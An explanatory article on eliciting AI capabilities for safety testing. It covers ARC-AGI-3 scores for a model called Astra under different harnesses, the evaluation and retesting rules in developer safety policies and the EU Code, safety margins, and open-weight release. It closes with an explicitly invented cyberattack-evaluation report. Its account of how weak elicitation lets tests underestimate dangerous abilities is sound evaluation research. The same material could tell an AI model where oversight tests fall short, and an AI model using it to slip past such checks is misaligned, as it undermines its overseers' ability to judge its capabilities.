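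ARC Prize ran Astra on games that are not public, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
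| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

How much reasoning effort helps depends on the harness. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points with the standard harness and less than one point with the adapter. A tester who used only the standard harness and varied the effort would not have seen a score above 62.7%. With that harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, so more effort didn't always help. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run.

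*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported a similar gap in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also show a gap in the same direction.

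### What each score can be used for

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two kinds of score makes progress look faster than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports (including TNW's own) compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92. Someone looking for emergent abilities could easily mistake the other 37 points for a jump in what the model can do.

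The adapter's score is more relevant to a safety test before release, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, which makes them closer to what users will have. But even that score isn't the most the model can achieve on every task. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

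A specially built harness can also contain part of the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a reason for caution about *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which Strands Agents, an agent toolkit maker, claims that score for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in the official test. To find out whether a harness helps in general, testers have to try it on tasks its builders haven't seen.

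### What the rules require about elicitation

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should handle safety and security. Signing the Code is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules start on 2 August 2026.

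According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. For example, they can adapt the prompts, tools, fine-tuning, computation at answer time and scaffolding (the software around the model).

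The companies' policies are looser. Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it seeks to apply appropriate scaffolding and computation, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but prescribes no method of elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, includes full elicitation in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

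Developers can easily fall short of these commitments. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

The EU Code's examples, Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's rules for assessing a model all omit numerical precision. The Code arguably covers it indirectly, since a developer who serves a model at 4 bits expects people to use it at 4 bits. Testing for a dangerous ability at full precision is usually the cautious choice, because rounding tends to lower scores. If the claim is about how useful a product is, the developer should test the version that customers will get.

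### When to test again

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute includes better methods as well as more computation, so tripling both computation and efficiency counts as a ninefold increase. The current policy instead requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

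Google DeepMind checks for new abilities when it finishes a round of further training. It repeats the full assessment before external release only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. OpenAI improves its models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it combines frequent automated tests with less frequent expert-led studies, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The EU Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life and another risk assessment before the developer updates its report on the model, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

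Retesting a model only when a new version appears would miss some improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled without any change to its parameters. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by also monitoring models after release and reviewing outside evaluations. A developer could also retest an old model whenever a new harness or prompting method clearly helps a similar one.

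### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin allows for what a test missed and for improvements that may come before the next one. Under the EU Code, developers must consider gaps in their evaluations when they set the margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level of ability before its next full assessment. It may adjust the thresholds, or test more often, if progress speeds up. Its assessment rules do not specify the size of this "safety buffer".

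An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, so that a model could be scaled up about six times before reaching a dangerous level. In 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise buffer.

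Emergent abilities are a good reason to doubt a fixed buffer. Curves A and B in the previous section both pass through 0.2% at 10²² FLOP, but six times as much computation would raise the score to about 10% on A and only about 1% on B. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its review of the earlier policy. It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving more smoothly with scale at the time. It added that quantitative predictions may become necessary.

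A company can also act as a precaution before it is sure that a model has an ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Acting when an ability can't be ruled out is stricter than waiting for a test to show it, but it still depends on elicitation. If poor elicitation gives a score near zero, the developer may wrongly believe it has ruled the ability out.

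### Publishing the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit the number of attempts, filter requests and withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can choose the prompt, the harness, the fine-tuning and the precision. The developer can't withdraw those copies if someone later finds a better way to use them.

Google DeepMind notes that others may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. This applies especially to models released with open weights. A test before such a release should include fine-tuning, because moderate fine-tuning has raised models from chance level to well above it. It should also exclude filters that run only on the developer's servers. The safety margin may need to be larger too, because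 better training methods have kept raising the mathematics scores achievable with the same amount of pre-training.

Low precision lets more people run a published model. At 4 bits, for example, LLaMA-30B fits on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card with little loss in its scores. Testing at 16 bits gives a better idea of the most the model can do, and testing at 4 bits shows what people with cheaper hardware can do with the model.

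Google DeepMind's framework does not rule out publishing the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. The company can waive its usual security level if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, but it must still find the remaining risk of harm acceptable.

### An example of a test report

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. It has 50 exercises on simulated networks and has decided to delay release if the model can solve half of them. This invented report gives results for ordinary use and for a determined effort:

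| Condition | Ordinary use | Determined effort |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 8 bits, as served | 16 bits |
| Fine-tuning for the task | none | 2,000 solved exercises, none from the test |
| Prompt | the product's own | best of 10, chosen on 20 other exercises |
| Tools | running code | running code and standard security software |
| Long conversations | product's compaction | product's compaction |
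| Safety filters | on | off |
| Limit per attempt | 100,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Attempts per exercise | 1 | 10 |
| Exercises solved at least once | 6 of 50 (12%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 6% to 24% | 26% to 52% |

A program decides whether each attack worked, so counting any success in ten attempts is reasonable. The report should also name the exact model version and include the prompts, the success rate on each exercise and a record of every attempt. ARC Prize similarly publishes replays of its games, states each model's settings and declares any tools.

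The score from the determined effort is below the company's limit of 50%, but its confidence interval extends above it. The interval accounts only for chance in which 50 exercises the company chose, not for a better harness that someone might build next month. The company would therefore have little basis for saying that the model is safely below the limit.

The two columns differ in too many conditions for us to tell which one changed the result. To measure the effect of rounding, for example, the company would have to repeat the determined effort at 8 bits and keep everything else the same. Changing one condition at a time could still miss a combination that works unusually well, as Astra's results show.

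### How much elicitation is enough

Thorough testing is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000 at retail prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one run of a UK AI Security Institute exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, the 500 attempts in the example would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. Frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six because the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

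Better elicitation doesn't always cost more, though. The provider adapter gave Astra higher scores at a lower cost at every effort level, and ARC Prize found it used 49% fewer tokens on runs solved with both harnesses.

Scores from a determined effort can also overstate what ordinary users will get. Someone using the product in the example would see a success rate nearer 12% than 38%, and may lack the skill to fine-tune a model or build a harness. If the fine-tuning examples are close to the test, the model may have learned the ability from them. A customer comparing products needs the score under ordinary use. But a cyberattack needs only one capable group, so the average user's success rate is a poor measure of that risk.

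How much effort a test needs therefore depends on who might misuse the model and how much they could spend, which is also the standard in the EU Code. A developer could save money by running a cheap test first and the full one only if the result comes close to the limit. This works badly for an emergent ability if the cheap test uses weak elicitation. For example, LaMDA's direct answers to arithmetic word problems gave almost no indication of how well it could do with a chain of thought. The cheap test should use the best prompt and harness the developer already has, and save money by using fewer tasks and attempts.
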